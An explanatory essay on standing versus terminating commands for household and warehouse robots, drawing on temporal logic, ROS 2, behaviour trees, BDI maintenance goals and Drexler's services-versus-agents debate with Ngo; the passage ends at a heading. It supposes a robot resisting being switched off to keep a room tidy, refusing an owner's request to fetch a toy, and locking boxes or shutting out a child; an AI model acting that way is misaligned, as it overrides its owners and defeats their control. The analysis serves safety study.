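# Standing instructions and tasks that end in always-on household and warehouse robots

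## Two kinds of command and the robots that receive them

People give robots two kinds of command. A terminating task, such as telling a home robot to "tidy the living room," is over once the robot reaches a stated result, such as the toys being in their bin and the cushions back on the couch. A standing instruction, such as "keep the living room tidy," has no point of completion. The difference bears on AI safety because it may separate a robot that provides a service from an agent that holds a goal over time, though it is far from obvious that it does.

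Suppose the robot carries out the standing instruction by checking the living room every 30 minutes from 8:00 to 19:30, which makes 24 checks a day. At many of them it finds nothing to do, and at the others it clears up and returns to its charger. Warehouse robots can receive the same two kinds of command. If a shift manager tells a robot to "scan aisle 4 for spills", the job ends when the robot has gone down the aisle and reported, whereas "watch aisle 4" has no set end.

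Both examples are realistic. In *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, puts "tidy the living room" near the top of the list of jobs that people would give a home robot, and calls it very hard for robots, partly because a living room keeps changing. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure tested a later model, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task, which was Figure's criterion for success, in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that Figure had trained without its dataset of human behaviour. Nobody could apply that criterion to "keep the living room tidy", because that task is never complete.

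The nearest existing product for the warehouse is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot patrols a site and takes pictures at chosen points, and the company's Orbit software checks them for hazards such as spills. In April 2026 the company added Google's Gemini models to Orbit so that it could reason about a scene as well as detect things in it, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026).

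### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

Programmers of software agents have long used the same distinction under other names. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, define an achievement goal as one that an agent adopts to bring about some state and drops once that state has come about. An agent keeps a maintenance goal indefinitely. It monitors a condition, tries to stop it from failing, and acts to restore it if it fails anyway. In their example of a Mars rover, performing a science experiment is an achievement goal, and always having enough charge to drive back to base is a maintenance goal. A home robot also has to keep itself charged whatever its owner asks for, so even one that only receives terminating tasks may have a maintenance goal or two in its software.

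Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, can define the two kinds of goal precisely. Let p be a statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the living room is tidy". F p, read "eventually p", holds at moment i if p is true at some moment k ≥ i. G p, read "always p", holds at moment i if p is true at every moment k ≥ i. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, write achievement goals in the F form and maintenance goals in the G form. Combining the operators gives G F p, "again and again p", which holds if at every moment p is true then or at some later moment, so there is no last moment at which p is true.

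Roboticists use all three forms. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and derived a catalogue of 22 recurring patterns. The catalogue separates coverage, where a robot must reach a set of places, from surveillance, where it must keep returning to them. The basic coverage pattern, "visit", is F p for each place, where p means "the robot is there". The basic surveillance pattern, "patrolling", is G F p. The "global avoidance" pattern, which keeps a robot out of some place for the whole mission, uses G alone.

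| Formula | In words | Example | What a finite record can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | eventually p | "Tidy the living room"; "scan aisle 4 for spills" | One moment with p proves it |
| G p | always p | "Never go into the nursery" | One lapse refutes it; nothing proves it |
| G F p | again and again p | "Watch aisle 4" | No finite record proves or refutes it |

The last column follows from the definitions and makes precise the idea that a standing instruction has no point of completion. After one tidy moment, F p is true whatever happens later, and the robot can stop. What has happened so far is never enough to make G p or G F p true.

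"Keep the living room tidy" cannot be a case of G p in a house where people live, although it looks like one. Suppose a child tips out a box of blocks at 10:07. G p requires p at every moment, so it is now false of the day as a whole, however quickly the robot puts the blocks back. On the 30-minute schedule, the robot does not find the blocks until 10:30. A robot that watched the room continuously would tidy sooner, but G p would still be false because the mess comes before the tidying. The only way to make G p true would be to stop the child from playing in the room, which no ordinary owner means by the command.

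The owner means something closer to "whenever the room is untidy, make it tidy again", which in symbols is G(¬p → F p), with ¬ for "not" and the arrow for "if ... then". Dastani and colleagues call this reactive maintenance, as opposed to proactive maintenance, in which the agent foresees a failure and prevents it. G(¬p → F p) is equivalent to G F p. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so F p is already true whenever the room is tidy, and the condition "whenever the room is untidy" adds nothing.

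But G F p is too weak on its own because it sets no deadline. A robot that tidied up once a year, every year, would satisfy it. The owner also wants the tidying to happen soon, and the schedule determines how long each mess waits. The blocks from 10:07 wait 23 minutes. A mess made just after a daytime check waits almost half an hour, plus the time the robot takes to clear it. One made just after the 19:30 check stays on the floor for twelve and a half hours.

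"Watch aisle 4" has the same logical form, but here p, the statement that must keep coming true, is that the robot has gone down the aisle and looked. The robot can make that true by itself. If it finds a spill, it reports it, and someone else cleans it up. This instruction keeps information current, whereas the earlier one restores a condition in the world.

### How a run ends

A run is one stretch of robot activity, from its start until some test ends it. (The usual term in machine learning is "episode".) Under "keep the living room tidy", each of the 24 checks starts a run, and each run ends even though the instruction does not. A run can end in success, failure or cancellation, or when it reaches a time limit, and who decides that it has ended can vary.

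For example, ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, handles long jobs through exchanges called actions. ROS 2's *Understanding actions* describes how a program called the client sends a goal to a program called the server, which carries it out, sends feedback along the way and returns a result. ROS 2's *action_msgs/msg/GoalStatus Message* lists the states that a goal can be in, three of which are final. A goal is "succeeded" if the server achieved it, "aborted" if the server ended the job without anyone asking it to, say because the gripper jammed, and "canceled" if the client asked for a stop.

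The robot's own software normally decides both success and failure. The owner may disagree about whether the room is tidy, but the run is over by then. Some products give the software a good deal of latitude. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* describes patrols that Spot can pause, redirect or end based on what it sees, without an operator. Cancellation comes from outside, either from a person using an app or from another program whose plan has changed. Even so, a goal enters the "canceling" state only after the server accepts the request.

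ROS 2 has no separate status for a time limit, so an expired timer will show up as a cancellation or an abort, depending on which side tracked the time. Gymnasium, a toolkit for reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward), treats time limits more carefully. Its *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches an end that belongs to the task, such as success, failure or the robot falling over. It is truncated when something outside the task cuts it off, typically a time limit set by an engineer. The system in training has no information about such a limit. If the time limit is part of the task itself, reaching it counts as termination, and the system should be able to observe how much time is left.

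The distinction between termination and truncation changes what the system learns. Many learning methods estimate the value of an action as r + γ · max Q, where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor applied to future reward, and max Q is the estimated value of the best next action. At a termination, the estimate is just r because nothing follows. At a truncation, the second term stays because the task would have continued. A programmer who treats a truncation as a termination trains the system as if no reward could follow the time limit.

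### Three layers, three time scales

Current general-purpose robots usually divide the work between two models, one that draws up a plan and another that turns the plan into low-level commands. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this as the design of many humanoids. A robot under a standing instruction also needs a third layer to start it again after each run.

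The lowest level is the policy, the learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes instructions in words because it is built on a model trained on images and text. Policies work in fractions of a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one network that sets targets for all the robot's joints 200 times a second and another beneath it that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

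The planner sits above the policy and splits a request into jobs that the policy can do. Models trained on images and text often fill this role too, according to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Planners work over seconds and minutes. In Figure's longest demonstration of Helix 02, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 separate actions, or about one every four seconds. The policy, which sets joint targets 200 times a second, would have set them about 48,000 times in those four minutes. Google DeepMind's current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles tasks that take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The planner observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*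 (Parada, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers connect VLAs and navigation software to the planner as tools, which it calls as needed.

The planner works only until the task is done, so something else has to start the 8:30 check. That is the standing loop, a scheduler or trigger that stays active between runs and starts new ones. It runs for hours, days or however long the owner leaves it on. The documentation of OpenClaw, a program that runs AI software agents rather than robots, describes one clearly. A "heartbeat" wakes the model every 30 minutes by default. Users can restrict it to certain hours of the day and can have each run begin in a fresh session with no record of earlier conversations. In another version of the documentation, the setup process creates a job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes. A planner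 and a policy started by such a timer would be more or less the living-room robot.

It is hard to say which of these layers holds the instruction "keep the living room tidy". The policy may never receive it. In the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 system, the planner gave the policy a separate plain-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025), so in the living room the policy would get something like "pick up the cup". The planner might receive only "check the living room and tidy it if necessary", and finish within minutes. The loop lasts all day, but it may consist of a timer and a line of text. An engineer could instead build a planner that keeps the standing instruction in memory between checks and plans around it. The owner might not be able to tell the two designs apart.

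### Service or agent

The question of where the line falls comes from a proposal in Eric Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of many services instead of one general agent. LessWrong, an online forum, defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The opposite is an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Anyone who wants to build AI out of services needs a test for what counts as one, and always-on robots are hard to classify with the obvious tests. Each of the 24 daily checks looks like a service, but the arrangement that produces them has no time limit.

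There are four main views on whether it matters that a system's tasks end. The first is that a system whose tasks end provides a service, while a system under a standing instruction is an agent with a lasting goal. The second is that a standing instruction is only a series of jobs that each end, so it creates no new kind of system. The third, which opposes both, is that an ending does not limit effort, because a system may go to great lengths for a result it has to reach only once. The fourth is that systems differ in how far ahead they look when choosing what to do, and in what they carry over from one run to the next.

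## The case that an ending is the line

An instrumental goal is something that a system seeks because it helps with almost any further goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A robot with such goals could be dangerous whatever its owner had asked for, because it would have a reason to avoid its off switch. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that a wide range of goals lead to these five, but argues that nearly all practical work falls outside that range or could do so.

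His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Instrumental goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources come from final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future.
2. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (This is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis".) A very intelligent system can therefore have a small goal that is soon over.
3. For a system doing a task of bounded scope and duration, pursuing long-term instrumental goals brings no net benefit and wastes resources.
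4. Developers who optimize a system for such a task can therefore train those pursuits out of it, along with any planning that the task does not need.
5. So systems optimized for bounded tasks need not seek self-preservation or resources, however intelligent they are.

Drexler's main example is machine translation. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives. A better version might contain a lot of knowledge about history and chemistry, which would help it translate books on those subjects, but it would still have no goal that extends past the translation. Drexler calls tasks of this kind episodic.

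The living-room robot shows why premise 3 is plausible. Suppose the robot could spend 30 minutes moving its charger to a better place, which would save one minute at every later check. If the owner has asked for a single tidying, the move wastes 29 minutes. If the owner has said "keep the living room tidy", with 24 checks a day, the move has saved as much time as it took by 10:30 on the second morning. Similarly, switching the robot off at 11:45 makes no difference to a job that ended at 9:00, but under the standing instruction it prevents the last 16 checks of the day. Whether the robot takes any of this into account depends on its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action.

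Premise 4 depends on how developers train the system. Drexler says that stronger optimization tends to reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and training also penalizes resource use and unintended effects. A developer who rewards a tidy room without penalizing the use of time or energy has not met those conditions, even if every training episode ends.

Premise 4 is about training, whereas the ending at issue here belongs to a command. An owner who says "keep it tidy" instead of "tidy it" does not retrain the robot. If Figure or Google trained the policy on episodes lasting a few minutes, the policy is still optimized for bounded tasks when it receives a standing instruction. This is an inference from the argument, but it seems hard to avoid, and it means that the wording of the command may matter less than the length of the training episodes.

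### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion says "need not", which is weaker than "will not". It says that people can build highly intelligent systems without these goals. It does not promise that every task with an ending is safe, and Drexler himself reports a counterexample from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in about 1990. The goal of playing the best possible game of chess is narrow, and a game of chess ends, but turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it. The trouble there comes from "best possible" and from the lack of any limit on resources. (A well-known thought experiment about filling a cauldron turns on the same difficulty.)

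The argument also doesn't show that a task without an ending produces instrumental goals. Drexler says that the goals which do so are "limited to goals of indefinite scope and duration", and he exempts tasks of bounded scope and duration. "Keep the living room tidy" fits neither description, because its scope is bounded to one room but its duration is indefinite. Treating an ending as the line requires adding the premise that indefinite duration is enough by itself.

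The charger example gives that premise some support, since moving the charger saves time overall only because the checks go on. But it also suggests that the length of the task matters more than whether it ends. If the owner says "keep the living room tidy until 18:00", there are 20 checks, so moving the charger takes 30 minutes and saves only 20. If the deadline is instead "18:00 on this day in ten years", the task still has a definite ending, but the move would save far more time than it takes.

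### Limits on results, resources and time

"Bounded" can refer to limits on results, resources and time. Drexler applies all three to services in his conclusions, and LessWrong's definition includes the same three. A limit on results defines what counts as enough, and where. A limit on resources restricts what the system may use up or bring in, such as energy, tools, money or computing power. A limit on time sets when the work stops.

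These do not always occur together, as six commands for a home or warehouse robot show. None of the commands mentions resources, so the entries under "resources" assume an ordinary installation.

| Command | Limit on results | Limit on resources | Limit on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy the living room" | One room, tidy once | One robot, its battery, the bins in the house | Ends when the room is tidy, but has no deadline |
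| "Keep the living room tidy until 18:00" | One room, tidy again after each mess | The same | Ends at 18:00 |
| "Keep the living room tidy" | One room, tidy again after each mess | The same on any one day, with no total | None |
| "Watch aisle 4 and report spills" | Reports on one aisle | One robot, its battery and camera, with no total | None |
| "Unload this trailer" | The boxes in one trailer | One robot and one loading dock | Ends when the trailer is empty, but has no deadline |
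| "Keep the shelves stocked" | Full shelves | The stockroom, or the company's money if the system can order goods | None |

Two of the three standing instructions, "keep the living room tidy" and "watch aisle 4", lack only a time limit. Their results are as modest as those of the commands that end. A second living room would not help the robot keep the first one tidy, and a report on aisle 5 would not help it watch aisle 4.

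A missing time limit weakens the limit on resources a little. A battery and a charger cap the energy a robot uses in a day, but not the total it uses if the task never ends. This hardly matters for a robot that only uses household electricity. A robot told to "keep the shelves stocked" is limited by the stockroom if it only carries boxes from there. If the same system can also order goods, the missing time limit is more worrying, because the system can spend money for as long as the instruction stands. It then lacks two of the three limits unless someone gives it a budget.

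Commands with an ending are incomplete too. "Tidy the living room" ends when the room is tidy, which may never happen if one block is stuck behind a radiator. Drexler assumes that a service must finish its work "without undue cost or delay". The owner's words don't include that condition, so in practice an engineer has to add it as a time limit on the run.

Drexler does not always include time in his lists of limits. When discussing how developers should describe a task, he says that conventional objectives are bounded in purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. "Keep the living room tidy" could satisfy all four and so count as an ordinary bounded objective, though it would fail the formula in his conclusions, which also limits time.

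### Where an always-on home robot would fall

Drexler accepts that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that it is natural to model some of them as rational agents pursuing a goal. He treats agents as products that AI services can supply, since comprehensive services would include developing stable, task-oriented agents. So an always-on robot could be an agent in the everyday sense and still be the kind of system his argument treats as safe.

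Drexler also explains behaviour that looks like self-preservation. A self-driving car avoids crashing because that is part of doing its job properly, and it needs no plan for its own future to do this. He calls the tendency a tropism, the word for a plant's growth towards light. A home robot that returns to its charger when the battery runs low would presumably be another example.

Most of the evidence suggests that Drexler would class the robot that keeps the living room tidy as a "service", though this is an inference. He lists continuous existence among the features that living things need and engineered systems can do without, because software can start on demand. (The 2026 essay *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls his rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking, and this is a good example.) A robot that a timer wakes 24 times a day does start on demand, even though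 it sits in the corner all day. His treatment of self-driving cars supports the same reading. They act in the world for years, but they learn centrally from the whole fleet's pooled experience, and the software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. People don't think of a car as unbounded just because its owner hasn't set a date for the last trip.

Some of Drexler's points count against this case. He warns that human-like skills bring special risks because they allow direct engagement with the world, and he includes flexible, adaptive action in the physical world among those skills. He also says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, or between agents and non-agents, which makes it awkward to use his argument to draw one.

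He would most likely call the timer-driven robot a service. A robot whose planner kept the standing instruction in memory for months would be closer to a task-oriented agent, and he would probably accept it as long as its scope and resources stayed bounded. If so, he treats the task's ending as one limit among several, and a system can do without it if the others are tight.

### Objections from Richard Ngo

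Richard Ngo (2019) wrote *Comments on CAIS* (short for "comprehensive AI services") after several conversations with Drexler. He agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

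Ngo raises the objection most directly relevant to endings. He accepts that developers can train many services to be naturally bounded and short-sighted, but doubts that they can do so for an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale, because it would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. Every job the overseer hands out might then end while its own work continued. In a home robot, the planner and the standing loop share the overseer's role. Google's current planner runs for minutes and stops when the task is done, but a household might want one that schedules the tidying around the laundry, the guests and the school holidays.

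Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer by splitting the overseer into bounded services as well. Drexler's report supports that answer, since it lists the jobs of consulting users, choosing systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and making upgrades, and describes each as bounded in scope and duration. The disagreement is then about whether a divided overseer could compete with a single one. For tidying, it probably could, because almost all the information needed for the 10:30 check is visible on the floor at 10:30, and little is lost by starting afresh. Restocking is harder to split, because a good decision about what to order today depends on weeks of sales and on orders that have not arrived yet.

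Ngo also argues that many complex tasks do not split neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he cannot see how separate services would share that work. He adds that people reuse the same faculties for most tasks, so merging services that need similar faculties would be more efficient. Drexler replies that specialization has large and lasting advantages, in companies and in machines. He cites a translation system that learned to divide its work among thousands of small expert networks. But Ngo accepts modules and objects to requiring that people specify or understand them, and those expert networks found their own specialties in training.

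On this point, robotics has developed more in line with Ngo's view. Figure tested a single model on living rooms, towels and beds, whereas on a strict reading of the services picture we would expect three models. This is evidence against the forecast that AI will consist of many narrow systems, but it weakens the argument about endings much less. Drexler says that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task, as a translation system does, and a model that can do a hundred household jobs can still do one of them and stop.

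A third objection is that people will stop making the decisions. Ngo argues that there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. He argues that the narrow systems will then merge into one that makes the decisions, and that someone may give it an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler replies that an AI good enough to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options, that strategy seldom requires superhuman speed, and that senior people will not readily give up their authority. He also regards human oversight as part of the task, since a service is meant to give people what they want.

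This reply is more convincing for boardrooms than for warehouses. Drexler expects people to hand over "tactical" decisions where speed matters, and deciding which shelf to fill next looks tactical. A shift manager who had to approve every trip to the stockroom would soon ask for a standing instruction. The two men agree on the danger of the final step. Ngo reports that Drexler considers a system with an unbounded company goal dangerous, and more relevant than other threats. In his report, Drexler describes a system with internet access whose objective is to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts, and he points out that it could profit from crashing a power grid.

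### Commercial pressure to stay on

Customers and companies may also prefer services that do not end. The more closely a company fits a service to one person's needs, the more each copy of it resembles an agent acting for that person. A robot that has learned where the blocks go and when the baby sleeps is worth more than one that must be told every time, and a customer who has taught it is less likely to switch to a competitor. Personalization doesn't make every service more valuable (few people want it for broadband, for example), and a company could sell cleaning visits that each have an end. But familiarity with the household seems to be worth paying for in household help.

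Drexler's case for central learning addresses part of this. A thousand robots that pool their experience gain it a thousand times as fast as one robot alone, and the company can test an upgrade before sending it out. So a robot can become more skilled without staying on. But pooled experience will not show where a particular family keeps its blocks. That information has to be stored somewhere, perhaps in a file that each run reads at the start, and a system that carries such a file from day to day is a little less like a translator given a single sentence.

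He offers few reassurances about the pressure itself. He says that competition for market share can produce systems that appeal to people but harm them, citing XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to maximize the length of its conversations. He also expects the human organizations that use AI services to pursue instrumental goals themselves. A robot company that charges by the month has its own reasons to keep its robots running. It could make the standing instruction the default setting and the cancel button hard to find, even if no robot plans to stay switched on.

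## The case that a standing instruction is a series of jobs that end

The instruction "keep the living room tidy" may amount to no more than "tidy the living room" carried out many times. The robot watches the room, notices a mess, runs one job to clear it, and goes back to watching when the job ends. On this view, all of the robot's work consists of tasks that end, and only the trigger that starts them continues. A thermostat works in much the same way. It runs the boiler until the room reaches the set temperature, then does nothing until the room cools. It may do this for twenty years without anyone thinking of it as an agent with a lasting goal.

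The formula for reactive maintenance, G(¬p → F p), already suggests that a standing instruction is a series of jobs that end, since it puts an achievement goal, F p, inside a rule that always applies. If a standing instruction is nothing more than that, Drexler's argument about bounded tasks applies to each job the robot does, whether a person or a timer starts it.

### The life cycle of a maintenance goal

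Programmers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have worked out this cycle in detail. A BDI agent is a program that chooses what to do from a store of beliefs about the world and a store of goals. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, write a maintenance goal as maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F), which has six parts:

| Part | What it is | In the living room |
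|---|---|---|
| C | The condition to keep true | The toys are in their bin and the cushions are on the couch |
| π | A way of predicting whether C will stay true | "The children get home at 15:30" |
| R | The recovery goal, for when C is false | "Tidy the living room" |
| P | The preventive goal, for when C is about to become false | "Close the toy box" |
| S | The success condition, which retires the goal | The family has moved out |
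| F | The failure condition, which also ends it | The gripper has broken |

Thangarajah and colleagues require both R and P to be achievement goals, which earlier work had not specified. An agent therefore acts on a maintenance goal only through goals that end.

Harland and colleagues give the maintenance goal four states: inactive, monitoring, active and suspended. On the morning when a child tips out the blocks, the living-room robot would go through them like this:

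1. At 8:00 the owner switches the instruction on, and the goal goes from inactive to monitoring. The robot checks C but runs no plans.
2. At 10:07 the blocks land on the floor. Nothing changes in the software, because the agent acts on its beliefs and still believes that the room is tidy.
3. At 10:30 the robot looks again and finds that C is false. The goal becomes active, and the agent adopts R.
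4. R has a life cycle of its own. The agent finds a plan, carries it out, and drops R once C is true again.
5. The maintenance goal goes back to monitoring.

If the agent suspends the goal, for instance because the owner has asked for quiet, it stops checking C and aborts any recovery or preventive job. If a recovery job fails, the agent tries again, unless the programmer has written F so that one failed recovery ends the maintenance goal.

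*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) works through an example based on NASA's Curiosity rover. During the third of four steps in an experiment, the rover predicts that its battery will fall below 10%. It suspends the experiment, adopts the goal of charging, drops that goal when the battery is full, and resumes the experiment. The maintenance goal of keeping the battery from falling below 10% has "false" as its success condition, so it can never succeed, but it leads to activity only once in the day. The article calls maintenance goals "goals of monitoring", which may give rise to other goals but do not directly cause activity.

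This supports the comparison with a thermostat. The agent stores C all day, just as a thermostat stores its setting. The agent's programmers call C part of a goal, but calling a thermostat's setting a goal would not change what the thermostat does.

### The same pattern in robot software

Most commercial robots do not run BDI programs, but their software often has the same structure. In ROS 2, for example, a high-level program may call an action to send the robot to a waypoint, as ROS's *Actions* describes. The action ends in success, abort or cancellation, and the high-level program, not the action, determines what happens next.

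Many engineers write the high-level program as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and jobs that the software works through repeatedly. On each pass, every job it reaches returns success, failure or "running". Engineers can wrap a job to change how it ends, and ROS's *py_trees.decorators module* documents a set of these wrappers for one behaviour-tree library. "OneShot" runs a job to completion once and afterwards returns the same result without running it again. "Timeout" stops a job that takes too long and returns failure. "Repeat" runs a job until it has succeeded a given number of times, or indefinitely if that number is −1.

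Suppose an engineer puts "Repeat" around a job that checks the living room and tidies it if necessary. Setting the number of repeats to 1 gives the robot a task that ends, while setting it to −1 makes the job repeat indefinitely, as a standing instruction. The robot uses the same planner, policy and skills in both cases, which is one of the strongest points for this side of the argument.

The "Repeat" wrapper also fails as soon as the job inside it fails, so a robot set to repeat indefinitely would stop for good the first time it could not reach a block. *repeat_node.h File Reference* (Colledanchise and Faconti, 2024) describes a similar wrapper in another library, BehaviorTree.CPP, which runs a job several times as long as the job succeeds. To keep the robot going after a failure, the engineer has to add another wrapper, such as the one in the first library that reports every failure as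 a success.

Very little passes from one run to the next. In PickNik's software for robot arms, a similar wrapper counts successful runs and resets the count to zero if a run fails or the program halts the job. It holds no information about the room or the people in it. Some of the "heartbeat" loops that wake software agents also give the model a memory to read, but a standing instruction does not need one.

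### What the robot owes when the mess keeps coming

The formula G F p, "again and again p", is too weak for "keep the living room tidy" because it sets no deadline. Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* that it is often also too strong. Suppose a customer-service department wants an agent to keep its inbox empty. If customers write faster than the agent can answer, the inbox never empties and G F p is false, however hard the agent works. Similarly, a cleaner is not at fault if people keep sending him away because they are using the room. G F p can't distinguish an agent that tries and falls behind from one that does nothing, because it doesn't separate changes the agent causes from changes the world causes.

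Baral and colleagues propose k-maintainability instead. A goal is k-maintainable if the agent can restore the condition p within k steps whenever nothing interferes for that long. The exact definition uses a set E of desired states and a control K, a rule that assigns an action to each state. K k-maintains E if, from every state that the agent and its surroundings can together bring about, an agent that follows K without interference reaches a state in E within k steps. This means that at every moment, either p comes true within the next k steps or something interferes.

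Suppose a living room has three toys that can be out of place, and a robot can put one away per step. The state n is the number of misplaced toys, from 0 to 3. The child can increase n by 1 as long as a toy is left in the box. E contains only n = 0, and K is the rule "if n is more than 0, put a toy away". From the worst state, n = 3, an undisturbed robot reaches n = 0 in three steps, so the room is 3-maintainable. It is not 2-maintainable, because two steps from n = 3 lead only to n = 1.

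Now suppose the child takes out a toy every time the robot puts one away. The number of misplaced toys alternates between 3 and 2, so the room is never tidy and G F p is false. The robot still 3-maintains the room, because it keeps working and will have the room tidy within three steps once the child stops. A robot that sat still whenever it saw three toys on the floor would not meet the standard, since it would never get from n = 3 to n = 0. The standard does not require the robot to keep the room tidy while the child is playing, or to do anything about the child.

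The robot can also guarantee that "at most two toys on the floor" will come true again and again, which is slightly more than that. When all three toys are out, the child has none left to drop, so the robot moves next and n falls to 2. Baral and colleagues find the same thing in a larger example with two storage areas that hold three objects each. Objects arrive in the first area, and the agent moves them to the second and processes them there. In the worst case, it needs six undisturbed steps to empty the first area and nine to empty both. If objects keep arriving, no agent can guarantee to empty the first area, but one can guarantee to keep bringing it down to two objects.

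The owner can also use k to judge how good the service is. If a step lasts a minute, k is about 33 during the day on the 30-minute schedule, and the overnight gap of 750 minutes raises it to about 753.

Baral and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a k-maintaining control or shows that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in linear time for small k. In outline, the algorithm works out how many steps each state is from E if only the agent acts, then excludes any state from which the world could push the agent more than k steps from E or somewhere with no way back. An earlier method for general temporal-logic goals would take time exponential in k.

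The polynomial result assumes that someone has listed all the states. If the programmer describes states by variables instead, such as one for each object, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. Three toys that can each be in or out of place give 8 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. The polynomial result is encouraging for a small model of a room, but no engineer could list every state of a real room.

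A single dead end makes a goal unmaintainable. If the child can push a block behind a radiator where the robot can't reach it, the robot can't maintain the room for any value of k, because the block will stay there however long the child is away. The engineer has to either define "tidy" so that it doesn't count blocks the robot can't reach, or use the failure condition F.

Robots also tend to follow plans of several actions, which changes in the environment can interrupt partway through. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, by Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, extends k-maintainability to such plans. The agent abandons a plan if the rest of it has become impossible, or if it sees a way to reach the main goal. In one example, the agent searches supermarket aisles for a person who may be walking around, and is certain to find them if they stand still for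 at least nine steps. A robot looking for someone in a warehouse would face much the same problem.

In the original definition, K depends only on the current state, and this is the feature that matters most to whether an always-on robot is a service or an agent. The robot needs no record of the past and no estimate of how long it will remain in use. The algorithm that constructs K does look ahead, but it can run before the robot leaves the factory, and after that the robot needs only a lookup table. A system can therefore carry out a standing instruction to a precise standard without keeping track of anything over time.

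### When the robot prevents the mess

So far the robot has only repaired lapses. The view is weaker for π and P, the parts of a maintenance goal that let an agent predict and prevent a lapse.

In Harland and colleagues' version, the agent adopts a preventive goal when the condition is true but the agent predicts that it will become false. The goal succeeds when the agent predicts that the condition will stay true, whereas a recovery goal succeeds once the room is tidy. To meet a preventive goal, the robot could close the lid of the toy box, lock the box, or shut the child out of the room. These are all jobs that end, and locking a box takes a few seconds. A standing instruction therefore still breaks down into tasks that end, but this is much less reassuring because the box stays locked after the job is over.

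Preventing a maintenance goal from failing can also affect the owner's other commands. Harland and colleagues write that if an achievement goal will cause a maintenance goal to fail, it seems rational for the agent to suspend or abort the achievement goal. A robot keeping the living room tidy might then refuse to fetch the train set.

The off switch is a more serious case. A purely reactive robot has no reason to avoid being switched off, because it detects no mess while it is off. But a robot that predicts what will happen in its absence might expect the room to be untidy by evening if someone switches it off at 11:45, and staying on would then count as prevention. The agent programmers do not discuss this. Their examples involve things like battery charge, and Harland and colleagues say that lookahead generally covers a limited time and is not fully reliable. Still, their definition of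 a preventive goal does not exclude staying on for this reason.

Engineers nevertheless have good reasons to add prediction. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, simulated a rover that had to visit up to 15 random places on a 20-by-20 grid. Its battery held 40 units, each move used one, and it could recharge at a depot in the centre. The reactive version of the maintenance goal took effect when the battery was down to 20 units, just enough to get back from the farthest corner, because a robot that can't predict always has to prepare for the worst case. The proactive version only required enough charge to get back from wherever the rover was. All the rovers reached all their destinations, but the proactive ones used less battery on average over 100 runs with both of the scheduling methods tested.

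The scheduler that Wu and colleagues designed also shows how prediction changes the cycle of watching, acting and stopping. An agent with a reactive goal can use a recovery plan only after a violation, whereas one with a proactive goal can use it at any time. A proactive goal is therefore always active and can affect every decision about what to do next. Even so, the agent waits if it has no other goals and no condition has failed.

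Owners will probably want some prevention too. In *Proactivity in Robots*, Grosinger defines a proactive robot as one that can generate its own goals and choose among them. Her example is a household robot that reminds a woman called Anna to take her pills at mealtimes, but only when a reminder would help. Most people would prefer that to a robot that waits until Anna is unwell.

### Limiting prevention to a list

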